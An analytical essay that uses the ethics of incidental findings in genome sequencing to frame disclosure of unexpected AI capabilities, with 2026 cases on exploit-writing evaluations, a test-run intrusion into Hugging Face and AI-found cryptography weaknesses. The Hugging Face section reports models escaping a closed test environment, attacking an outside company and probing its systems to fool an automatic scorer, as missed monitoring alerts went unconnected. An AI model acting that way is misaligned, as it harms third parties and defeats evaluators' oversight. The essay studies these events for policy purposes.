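# Incidental findings in genome sequencing as a precedent for disclosing unexpected AI capabilities

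## Unexpected results in genome sequencing and in AI testing

An incidental finding is a test result that lies outside the purpose of the test. Doctors encountered such findings long before genetic testing. For example, a colon scan also shows part of the kidneys, and occasionally a mass on one of them. Whole genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA, made the problem much bigger. Since about 2008, clinicians, lawyers and ethicists have argued over which of these results patients must be told about, and whether patients can refuse them in advance. Companies that build advanced AI models ("developers") now face a seemingly similar question, because they test their models for dangerous abilities and sometimes find one they had not predicted.

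*Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by President Obama's Bioethics Commission, opens with two cases that any rule about disclosure has to account for. In each, a woman learned by accident that she had a growth in her brain. One was a healthy medical student who had volunteered for a memory study. The researcher noticed a mass on her scan, and the student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. The other woman collapsed during a marathon, and the emergency team found a small tumor, which she and her doctors decided to monitor rather than treat. By 2013 she had been anxiously watching it for almost ten years, though it may never harm her.

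### From a blood sample to a report

Sequencing starts with a sample, usually blood, and a form on which the clinician describes the patient's symptoms and family history. The laboratory extracts the DNA, and a machine reads it in short fragments. Software then lines the fragments up against a reference genome and lists every difference, or variant. In *The MedSeq Project*, a randomized trial of sequencing in ordinary medical care, each genome had about 3 million variants.

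Nobody can read through 3 million variants, so software next filters out those too common to cause a rare disease and prioritizes those likely to damage a gene. In *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (2022), Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues surveyed a group of North American laboratories and found that filtering left an average of 66 to 314 variants per case, depending on the laboratory. Trained analysts review these by hand to determine what each variant does to its gene and whether the resulting disease fits the patient. This review takes an average of 7.3 hours per case and costs more than any other part of the analysis. The variants that pass it go into a report.

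The number of unexpected findings depends heavily on how the analyst filters the data. An analyst can search only the genes with a known link to the patient's symptoms, or search for anything that seems damaging, whatever disease it might cause. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend the wider search as the core of the analysis because it catches diagnoses that no one suspected, and they note that it also catches findings unrelated to the patient's complaint. For *Criteria for reporting incidental findings in clinical exome sequencing*, Saelaert, Mertes and colleagues (2019) interviewed 68 professionals at all eight of Belgium's genetics centers. The centers were mostly using the narrower search, analyzing limited panels of genes, and had seen few incidental findings. Mildred Cho, a bioethicist at Stanford, told the Bioethics Commission that the picture of data "popping out at you" misdescribes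 the work, since analysts have to decide what to look for.

The data are in the genome file whether or not anyone looks at them. A doctor investigating epilepsy wants to know about a handful of genes, but the same file may contain a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. *Incidental findings*, from the British health service's Genomics Education Programme, gives clinicians this example. In *The Right to Know—or Not*, Vence quoted Stephen Hauser, a member of the Commission, as saying that each of us has "scores of deleterious mutations" and that every whole genome sequence will pick them up. The file can also be used outside medicine, and *Genomic Testing for Human Health and Disease Across the Life Cycle* (Bilkey, Burns and colleagues, 2019) mentions ancestry, insurance and forensic work. The data also concern the patient's relatives, who share much of the same DNA and never agreed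 to a test.

Laboratories collect all this surplus partly because sequencing became cheap. According to the Bioethics Commission, the price of a whole genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $5,000 in 2013. A variant that has no known significance today may also turn out to matter in five years, and some laboratory software allows for this. *GeNePi* (Marangoni, Furia and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis system that saves the output of every filtering step, so that an analyst who finds no diagnosis can go back for the variants the filters discarded.

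### Laboratory, clinician, researcher

*The practice of genomic medicine* (Handra, Elbert et al., 2023) lists five parties to a genomic test: the patient, the regular doctor, a clinical specialist in genomics, the laboratory and whoever pays. For disclosure, the important division is between the laboratory and the clinicians. The laboratory finds the variant and judges how likely it is to cause disease, but it normally reports to a clinician and not to the patient. The clinician, who obtained the patient's consent and knows the medical history, tells the patient. In practice, the roles overlap somewhat. A clinical geneticist told Saelaert and colleagues that the laboratory geneticist and the clinician usually discuss an incidental finding together, and sometimes consult outside experts.

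Unlike clinicians, researchers sequence people to learn something general about a disease, and the person who gave the sample is a participant, not their patient. Their duty to that person is unsettled, at least in the United States. Schaare, Ward and Boccuto (2022), in *Incidental Findings in Study Participants*, found that federal research regulations neither require nor forbid returning incidental findings, and that no court had yet considered whether a researcher is liable for withholding them. They call it an ethical failure that the decision is left to the researcher's discretion.

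### The Commission's four kinds of finding

If a tester goes looking for something and finds it, the Bioethics Commission calls the result a primary finding. It then separates four other kinds:

- An anticipatable incidental finding is a result that the tester was not after, but that people already knew the test could produce. A hospital checks whether a man can give a kidney to his child, and learns that they are not biologically related.
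- An unanticipatable incidental finding is one that nobody could have connected with the test at the time. A consumer genetics company spots a health risk in a customer's old sample, because scientists have since discovered what the variant does.
- A secondary finding is something extra that the tester looks for on purpose, because an expert body recommends it. The standard example is a variant on the ACMG list, the minimum set of genes that American geneticists advise laboratories to check whatever the reason for sequencing.
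- A discovery finding comes from a test designed to turn up anything of interest, such as the whole-body "wellness scans" that some companies sell to healthy people.

Sources use these terms differently. The ACMG list originally used "incidental" for the results of a deliberate search, and Schaare and colleagues use "secondary" only for results that have some link to the aims of the study. The Commission's usage is the clearest of the three.

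*So rare we need to hunt for them* illustrates the scheme with the example of a cystic fibrosis study. A mutation in *CFTR*, the gene behind that disease, is an ordinary research finding. A mutation in *TP53*, a cancer gene, is a secondary finding if somebody searched for it and an incidental finding if nobody did, although the mutation and the danger to the participant are the same in both cases. The Commission expected many anticipatable incidental findings to become secondary findings over time, as expert bodies put them on lists.

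### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. To test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator starts with a threat category, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and then assembles tasks that stand in for a real attack. For network attacks, the tasks might involve breaking into practice systems with known weaknesses.

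The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability. An evaluator might rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, allow it many attempts, or train it further on similar problems. This matters because a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the evaluator didn't bring out the ability. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 12 of 40 break-in tasks from a bare prompt, and 25 with tools and several tries. If the developer has set its danger threshold at 20, the model crosses it only with the extra elicitation.

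The developer then compares the score with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, release it with extra protections, or hold it back. Developers set out these thresholds and responses in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

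These policies have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what they share, including an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's capabilities and commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before protections are ready. They also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, with sections on risk reports and outside review of those reports.

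A framework's list of threat categories works roughly like a gene panel. It determines where the evaluator will look, and therefore which results count as unexpected.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

In AI testing the word "unanticipated" covers at least three situations, and they do not raise the same problems.

A model can have an ability that falls outside every category its developer tests. Suppose a framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and the model is extremely good at working out who wrote an anonymous letter. No test would measure this ability, so someone would have to discover it by chance.

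A model can also do better than forecast in a category the developer tested. For example, a developer might expect its new model to solve a fifth of the hacking tasks and find that it solves four fifths.

An unexpected ability can also appear while a model is being tested for something else. For example, during a programming exercise, a model might find a flaw in the test environment and use it to reach files outside its permissions, which shows the evaluator that it has some hacking ability.

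Any match between these and the Commission's kinds of results has to be inferred from the definitions. The match is uneven because the Commission sorted results by what the tester was looking for rather than by how surprised the tester was.

The score above the forecast is a primary finding, not an incidental one, because the evaluator set out to measure hacking ability. Its value is alarming, like a blood sugar reading far higher than the doctor guessed. Most of the genomics debate has little bearing on it, since the ordinary expectation that a test's result goes to the person who needs it already applies. One could reply that a developer's main purpose is to build a product, so every danger test is a deliberate extra search and its results are secondary findings. This argument works for a business customer who is checking how well a model writes code and adds a hacking test on expert advice,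 but it is unconvincing for a test that exists only to measure danger.

What a model does during a test of something else is the closest AI counterpart to an incidental finding. The Commission counts a finding as anticipatable once people know the test can produce it, however rarely. After evaluators have seen one model break out of a programming exercise, the next breakout is therefore anticipatable, and a developer ought to have a plan ready. The evidence itself is less comparable. A genetic variant stays in a patient's DNA, so a second laboratory can check it from a fresh sample. A model's conduct depends on the prompt, the tools and chance, and it may not recur when evaluators try to reproduce it. Conduct is also evidence of what the model tends to do, as well as what it can do, and DNA has no such tendencies.

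An ability outside every category looks like an unanticipatable incidental finding, but the Bioethics Commission reserved that label for results that no one could have foreseen with current scientific knowledge. A danger that a developer merely failed to think of does not qualify. *A systematic approach to the disclosure of genomic findings* argues that a finder who had the expertise to foresee a result has a stronger duty to disclose it, and that a finder who could not have foreseen it has none. The first half of that rule would be demanding for AI developers, who usually know their own models better than anyone outside does. The second half would be a bad rule to import, because it excuses silence about the results that no one has prepared for. The Commission, by contrast, wanted researchers to have a process for unanticipatable findings and to assess any worrying one with expert help.

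Discovery findings also have a counterpart in AI testing. If a developer hires people to attack a model however they like and report whatever they find, nothing in their report is incidental. A developer can therefore reduce the number of findings classed as "unanticipated" just by testing more broadly, without changing how safe its models are.

### The question, and who has asked it

The rules that genomics developed for results nobody ordered may help guide a developer that discovers an AI ability nobody predicted. AI testing produced at least three such findings in 2026. Rules for these findings would need to settle whether testers have to look for them, how certain and serious a result must be before it is reported, whether anyone's advance consent counts, whom to tell, and who has to do the reporting. Genomics may be a better guide to some of these questions than to others.

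One web search and one search of a preprint archive found no work that applies the ethics of incidental findings to unexpected AI capabilities, though they could easily have missed a paper in a law or bioethics journal. The closest work found was *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which warns that a medical AI model given a specific clinical query may omit safety-critical findings outside that query. That paper concerns AI used to examine patients, not tests of the AI itself. For tests of the AI itself, the links between the two fields are inferences from the sources on each side, not positions that geneticists or AI developers have taken.

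## Three unexpected findings in AI testing in 2026 and who was told

In April, July and December 2026, developers disclosed three findings from tests of their models' hacking and codebreaking skills. Each time, the developer had to decide whether to reveal the model's ability and whether to reveal what the model had found, such as a flaw in someone else's software.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

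Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on April 7, 2026. Before the announcement, it tested how well the model could attack software. In some of the tests, a model has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. In others, it has to write an exploit, working code that uses the flaw, for instance to take control of a program.

Past results gave Anthropic little reason to expect much on exploits. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never managed to write one unaided. Mythos Preview did so routinely:

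| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Locating known vulnerabilities from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Taking complete control of fully updated open-source programs | 0 | 10 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a version of the Firefox test with 250 attempts, in which nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after the evaluators removed those bugs. The test also left out some of the browser's defenses, so a success there would not have been enough to attack a real user. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulation of the computers that run industrial equipment.

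The model also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was 27 years old. Carlini and colleagues counted thousands that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Human contractors had checked 198 of these and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it. During those weeks, the company let outside groups, including some government organizations, test it. Anthropic then decided against a general release and offered access to organizations that could use the model for defense. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, along with more than 40 others, and reports that Anthropic is funding their use of the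 model with $100 million in credits. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before a comparable model became widely available. That might happen soon, since Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

Anthropic noted in a footnote that its safety framework did not require any of this. The risks it assessed under the framework for this release were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research. Hacking was not among them, much like a gene left off a test panel, but Anthropic tested for it anyway.

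For the individual bugs, Anthropic used coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. Human experts check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers, because thousands of unchecked reports would overwhelm the maintainers. This review is slow, like the manual review of variants in a genome laboratory. By April 7 the maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the bugs, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of these it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the document is released. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the bug. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders will find some of the claims difficult to verify.

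In the Bioethics Commission's terms, the test scores are primary findings and the previously unknown bugs are secondary findings. The evaluators searched for the bugs on purpose, but mainly to measure the model. A bug that nobody knew about can't have been in the training data, so a model that finds one is not just remembering the answer. Carlini and colleagues describe the chance to get the bugs fixed as "an added benefit".

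### Whether the jump was predictable

Anthropic said that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This does not mean that nobody expected them. Early signs during training had already pointed to a very capable model. Anthropic was concerned enough to review the model's behavior for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review.

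The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on June 4 that the new abilities "should not have come as a surprise" (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. AI systems had also been finding real vulnerabilities for almost two years. One system found a flaw in a common database in 2024, a Berkeley team's models found 15 unknown vulnerabilities in the spring of 2025, and Google's found about 20 that summer.

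Anthropic's explanation supports Meserole's argument. If hacking skill comes from coding skill, a forecast of coding ability is also a rough forecast of hacking ability.

But Meserole's evidence is about writing software and finding flaws, where Mythos Preview improved moderately. Its dramatic improvement was in developing exploits. In late May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) still called this ability a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, another Anthropic publication. The model's ability to combine small pieces of an attack into a complete one had worried them most.

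Steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it will complete the attack in about 60% of attempts. Somebody tracking only the single steps would see ordinary progress and could miss the jump in completed attacks. The numbers are invented and don't prove that Mythos Preview improved in this way, but the example shows how Meserole and Anthropic could both be right.

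Other measurements are compatible with this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where the company placed the start of the change. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large.

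Both sides have interests here. Anthropic sells models, and a "step-change" is good publicity. The Forum runs a private channel for members to share information about AI threats, and Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. That request is easier to defend if nothing unexpected has happened.

If Meserole is right, a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking can't use surprise as an excuse for having no plan for disclosing it. But the people who need the warning may still be surprised. Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low, and the same is probably true of many programmers who maintain the affected software.

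### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI never planned to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It expected the models to stay in a closed test environment, but some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

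The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from press reports:

- Late May: An OpenAI team saw a model using the internet when it should have had no access.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported.
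- July 5: After the models' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests. The leaders of this response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.
- July 11 to 13: The break-in at Hugging Face reached its height.
- July 16: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, announced it without knowing who was responsible.
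- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19: An alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
- July 20: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, because the intruder had used them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI realized that the intruder was its own models.
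- July 21: OpenAI publicly took responsibility.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know it had anything to disclose. The more serious failure came earlier, when several groups of employees each saw part of the problem and nobody put the parts together. A hospital would fail in the same way if a laboratory noticed a worrying variant and never told the clinician.

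The public account also changed. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the break-in was an attempt to get the test's answers. The statement did not mention the warnings from May and June, whose significance OpenAI may not yet have understood. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that did cover them. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. They found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This explanation is more worrying than OpenAI's original one, and it reached the public five weeks later.

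Forlini noted that OpenAI did not disclose the exact instructions it had given the models. OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, so the public knows about the missed warnings in May and June only from OpenAI's own investigation.

Critics asked for more details within days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on OpenAI in late July, when the company was promising a technical report but gave no date. After the report came out, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complained that it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's report did. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a legal duty to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the models then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals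 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The article also doubts that Europe's existing duty to report such incidents covers a model that was never on the market.

Jake Williams, a security expert, told reporters that the models were not fully contained and that the episode was a failure of control. He is right that a better test environment would have prevented the break-in. But poor containment does not explain how the models could defeat a separate company's defenses, so OpenAI still had the models' ability to break in to disclose, as well as its own mistake.

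The break-in is an incidental finding because OpenAI was measuring how well models solve set tasks in a closed environment, not looking for attacks on outside companies. It was also anticipatable, because OpenAI staff had seen a model reach the internet in late May. Developers have even less reason to be surprised now, since Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

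### Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a discovery in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments secret (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies test how well their unreleased models can break it. They said they do this to learn what a model can do before release and to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act.

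Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement includes no forecast of the results, but the natural expectation was that widely used systems would hold up, because cryptographers come to trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it. The companies added that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist attack by quantum computers.

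The US government heard first. The companies wrote that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and then consulted closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for securing classified US networks, briefed its British counterparts. On December 2 it told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the advice that day. On December 3 the Financial Times reported where the discoveries had come from, and the two companies confirmed it two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

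Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Neither they nor the government has named the affected systems. It is also unclear how bad the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they might break a system completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it.

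Officials made the uncertainty worse by issuing a second message on the same day as the NSA's urgent advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and an organization may have to start long before the danger arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had planned to switch their own systems several years from now but have moved the change up to the first half of 2027. But a reader who didn't know which systems were weak, or by how much, could not tell which message to act on. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA at all (Paoletto, *Tech Giants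 Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On November 30 Anthropic had released unrelated papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. They included a theoretical attack that independent cryptographers judged impractical, but many people confused this work with the secret discoveries. By the end of the week, rumors were spreading online that the banking system was days from collapse, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that "people don't need to hoard food".

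Johnson called the disclosure process "messy and confusing". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The sharpest criticism came from Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, who objected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public was getting its information from the NSA, an agency that much of the field regards as hostile. NIST (2026), the civilian agency in charge of cryptographic standards, posted one short statement late on December 3 and did not link to it from its home page. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent. Soghoian believes that those who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

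The companies have a reasonable case for keeping their methods secret, and perhaps the names of the systems too, since attackers who knew the names would know where to look. They have a weaker case for waiting until December 5 to make clear that the weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers. Saying so on December 2 would have given attackers very little help and could have prevented several days of confusion.

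These weaknesses are secondary findings if the tests were mainly meant to measure the models. One could call them primary, since the companies also said they wanted to find weaknesses early. They are not incidental in either case, because Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for weaknesses in cryptography that billions of people rely on. The companies therefore had good reason to agree with officials beforehand on how to announce any they found.

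### An ability and what it uncovers

The joint statement says the cryptographic weaknesses "have always existed". Most disease variants have likewise been in the patient's DNA since birth, and sequencing only reveals them. But the models' ability to find the weaknesses is new. Anthropic and OpenAI did not compare their discovery to genetics, but the comparison suggests that genomics is a precedent for only part of the problem. Geneticists argue about whether to tell a patient about a variant, but they don't have to decide whether to reveal that sequencing can detect variants, because everyone involved already knows it can.

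The difference affects who needs to know. A flaw in a program concerns the people who maintain it and, through them, its users. Once users have installed a fix, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. A model's new ability concerns anyone whose software might contain flaws, as well as governments and other AI developers. No fix removes the ability, and other companies' models are likely to acquire it.

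The developers differed in what they disclosed. In April, Anthropic published detailed scores for Mythos Preview but kept nearly all of the bugs the model had found secret. In July, OpenAI did almost the reverse, though not as a deliberate policy. By July 8 it had told a software supplier about a flaw that its models had found and used, but the public did not learn that the models could do this until July 21. In December, both companies disclosed little beyond the fact that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography.

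Disclosing only the ability or only the flaw is difficult. The best proof of an ability is usually something found with it, so in April Anthropic had to offer hashes instead of its usual evidence. A warning also reveals information even if it doesn't name the flaw. Since December 5, every developer with a strong enough model has known that there is something to find in the cryptography now in use.

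Secrecy can therefore protect people only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The two companies worked separately and have not made clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the time between their discoveries would be the best available clue to how long that takes. Defenders would have to hurry much more if the gap were one week than if it were six months. Outsiders can't make this estimate because the companies have withheld the dates.

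## Whether testers must look for results nobody asked about

Anthropic could disclose Mythos Preview's hacking ability only because it had chosen to test for it. Disclosure rules don't help with dangers that nobody finds. Geneticists faced this problem in 2013, when their American professional body told laboratories to search for disease variants that no doctor had asked about.

### The ACMG's rule of 2013

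In March 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommended that whenever a clinician orders sequencing of a patient's genome or exome (its protein-coding part), the laboratory should also check a minimum list of 57 genes, soon cut to 56. The laboratory should report any pathogenic variant it finds there to the clinician, regardless of the patient's age or the reason for the test. A laboratory investigating a toddler's delayed development would therefore also look for variants that cause breast cancer in adults. At first, patients could avoid the search only by refusing sequencing altogether, though the ACMG later let them opt out.

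The list covered 24 conditions, mostly inherited cancers and heart diseases. The working group preferred conditions that another test could confirm, that doctors could treat or prevent, and that might cause no symptoms for years. It expected about 1% of patients to have a reportable variant.

The group called this "opportunistic screening" and argued that doctors had always done it. A doctor who sees a patient about stomach trouble also listens to the heart and lungs, and a radiologist checks the whole X-ray, not just the part that hurts. In sequencing, the patient is already under a doctor's care and someone has already paid for the data, so an extra search costs far less than screening the whole population. The group admitted that it lacked the evidence to prove a benefit and had relied partly on its members' clinical judgment.

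The extra search was also less thorough than an ordinary genetic test. Laboratories had to check the listed genes in the data they already had, but they didn't have to fill gaps in that data as they would for a gene the doctor had asked about. The working group worried that patients would take a negative result as proof that they were safe, so it wanted each report to explain how thorough the search had been.

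### A search is not an accident

Ross, Rothstein and Clayton (2013), in *Mandatory Extended Searches in All Genome Sequencing*, objected to the ACMG calling these results "incidental findings", because a laboratory instructed to search 56 genes is looking for them deliberately. They compared the rule to making a laboratory run 56 extra tests, including one for HIV, on every blood sample a doctor sent in for a cholesterol measurement.

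They also objected on medical grounds. Most of what doctors knew about the listed genes came from families with a lot of disease, and the same variant might be much less dangerous in someone whose relatives are healthy. New York had already seen this problem with Krabbe disease, a rare inherited disorder. When the state began screening newborns for it in 2006, experts expected 90% of the variants they found to cause illness in infancy. Five years later, 90% had turned out to be linked to the type that appears in adulthood, and the treatment had worked much less well than hoped. Healthy children were going through repeated invasive tests, and doctors could not tell their parents whether or when they would fall ill.

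All three joined a group of 18 critics who argued in August 2013 that the evidence was too thin to set a standard of practice. Public health bodies normally want proof that screening improves health before they offer it to people without symptoms. Randomized trials had shown this for high blood pressure, but nobody had measured what happens when laboratories routinely check these 56 genes in ordinary patients. The critics also doubted that the search took little work, citing a review of 1,000 exomes in which experts spent more than 92 hours on 239 variants that a database listed as disease-causing and confirmed only nine.

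Green, Lupski and Biesecker (2013), in *Reporting Genomic Sequencing Results to Ordering Clinicians*, defended the rule, which two of them had helped to write. They argued that most incidental findings in medicine also come from deliberate examination. A dermatologist treating a rash should notice a suspicious mole nearby, because dermatologists learn to examine the skin systematically. Radiologists learn to keep looking after they find the broken rib they were looking for, but also not to report every trivial oddity. Green and other defenders also argued that laboratories were already choosing for themselves what to look for, and that a short list with a high bar for inclusion would discourage them from reporting too much as well as too little.

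The critics reasonably objected to the X-ray comparison because a radiologist can't examine the ribs without seeing the lungs, while a laboratory can analyze the epilepsy genes without looking at *BRCA1*, a breast cancer gene. The dermatologist is a better comparison, since she could ignore the mole and has to make a small effort to check it. Whether a laboratory should make the equivalent effort depends on what the search finds and what it costs, and in 2013 nobody knew either. That uncertainty was a strong reason not to make the search a professional standard yet, but a much weaker reason to reject searching in principle.

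### A growing list in America and caution in Europe

The ACMG list has since grown from 56 genes to 59, 73, 78, 81 and now 84. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) adds *PLN*, which can cause heart failure and sudden death, and *ABCD1* and *CYP27A1*, which can cause severe neurological disease unless doctors treat it early. Nobody nominated a gene for removal. Ross and colleagues had predicted much longer lists and warned that doctors find it hard to stop a practice once they start it.

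The list's maintainers do reject some genes. One was *RUNX1*, which predisposes people to blood cancer. In one study, cancers had appeared in 62% of affected families, but nobody had measured the risk in people who were not selected because of illness. The decision on *ABCD1* was closer. After American states began screening newborns for the disease it causes, the disease's estimated frequency rose from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 4,000. Either doctors had been missing most cases, or screening was now finding people who would never get seriously ill. A majority voted to include the gene anyway, because treatment works only if it starts early.

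European geneticists have been much more cautious. De Wert, Dondorp and colleagues (2020) argue in *Opportunistic genomic screening. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* that a test counts as screening whenever the patient has no medical reason to have it, even if it takes place in a clinic. A doctor can rely on the best knowledge available when a patient asks for help, but needs much stronger evidence of benefit before looking for problems in a healthy person. They found that the evidence did not yet meet this standard, partly because early estimates of risk keep falling. In 2004, researchers estimated that 77% of people with a harmful variant in the tumor gene *SDHB* would develop a tumor by age 50, but later studies of healthy relatives put the figure near 20%.

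British guidance discourages searching even more strongly. In *Managing incidental findings*, Ellard and Baple (2026) tell National Health Service scientists that nobody expects them to search for such variants, and that they should design their filters to avoid incidental findings as far as possible. Their main reason is that the search would divert limited resources from the tests doctors ordered.

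Much of the difference is due to money. Many European health systems run on collective funds, so every hour spent on an extra search leaves less for other patients' care. Opportunistic screening also raises a question of fairness, because it benefits only people who happen to need sequencing for another reason. One solution is to offer screening to everyone. *Genomic Screening at a Single Health System* describes how Geisinger, a health care provider in rural Pennsylvania, invites patients to join its screening program regardless of symptoms or family history.

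### Whether researchers have to look

The ACMG wrote its rule for doctors' patients, not for research volunteers. The usual view in research ethics was that scientists did not have to look for health problems outside their study. In lecture slides at the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, the bioethicist Berkman called this assumption "Don't look, don't tell" and proposed revisiting it.

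Gliwa and Berkman argued that researchers could acquire a duty to look if the medical benefit grows, the burden on researchers shrinks, and participants are unlikely to get the information elsewhere. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, reach a similar conclusion from the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. Most ethicists already accept that researchers should report a dangerous, treatable variant they come across, and many give easy rescue as the reason. But if the benefit to the participant justifies the effort of reporting, it can also justify some effort in searching. Koplin and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for any variant worth reporting, as long as their institution can bear the cost. They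 concede that in 2020 the cost may still have been too high.

*Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* disputes the argument as it applies to brain scans. It counts a rescue as easy only if it is almost certain to help and barely burdens either side. A search for brain abnormalities takes skilled work, produces false alarms and often turns up things that doctors can't usefully treat. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Koplin and colleagues multiply the size of a benefit by its probability and do not require near certainty. Their version is more plausible, because you should throw a rope to a drowning man even if he will probably miss it.

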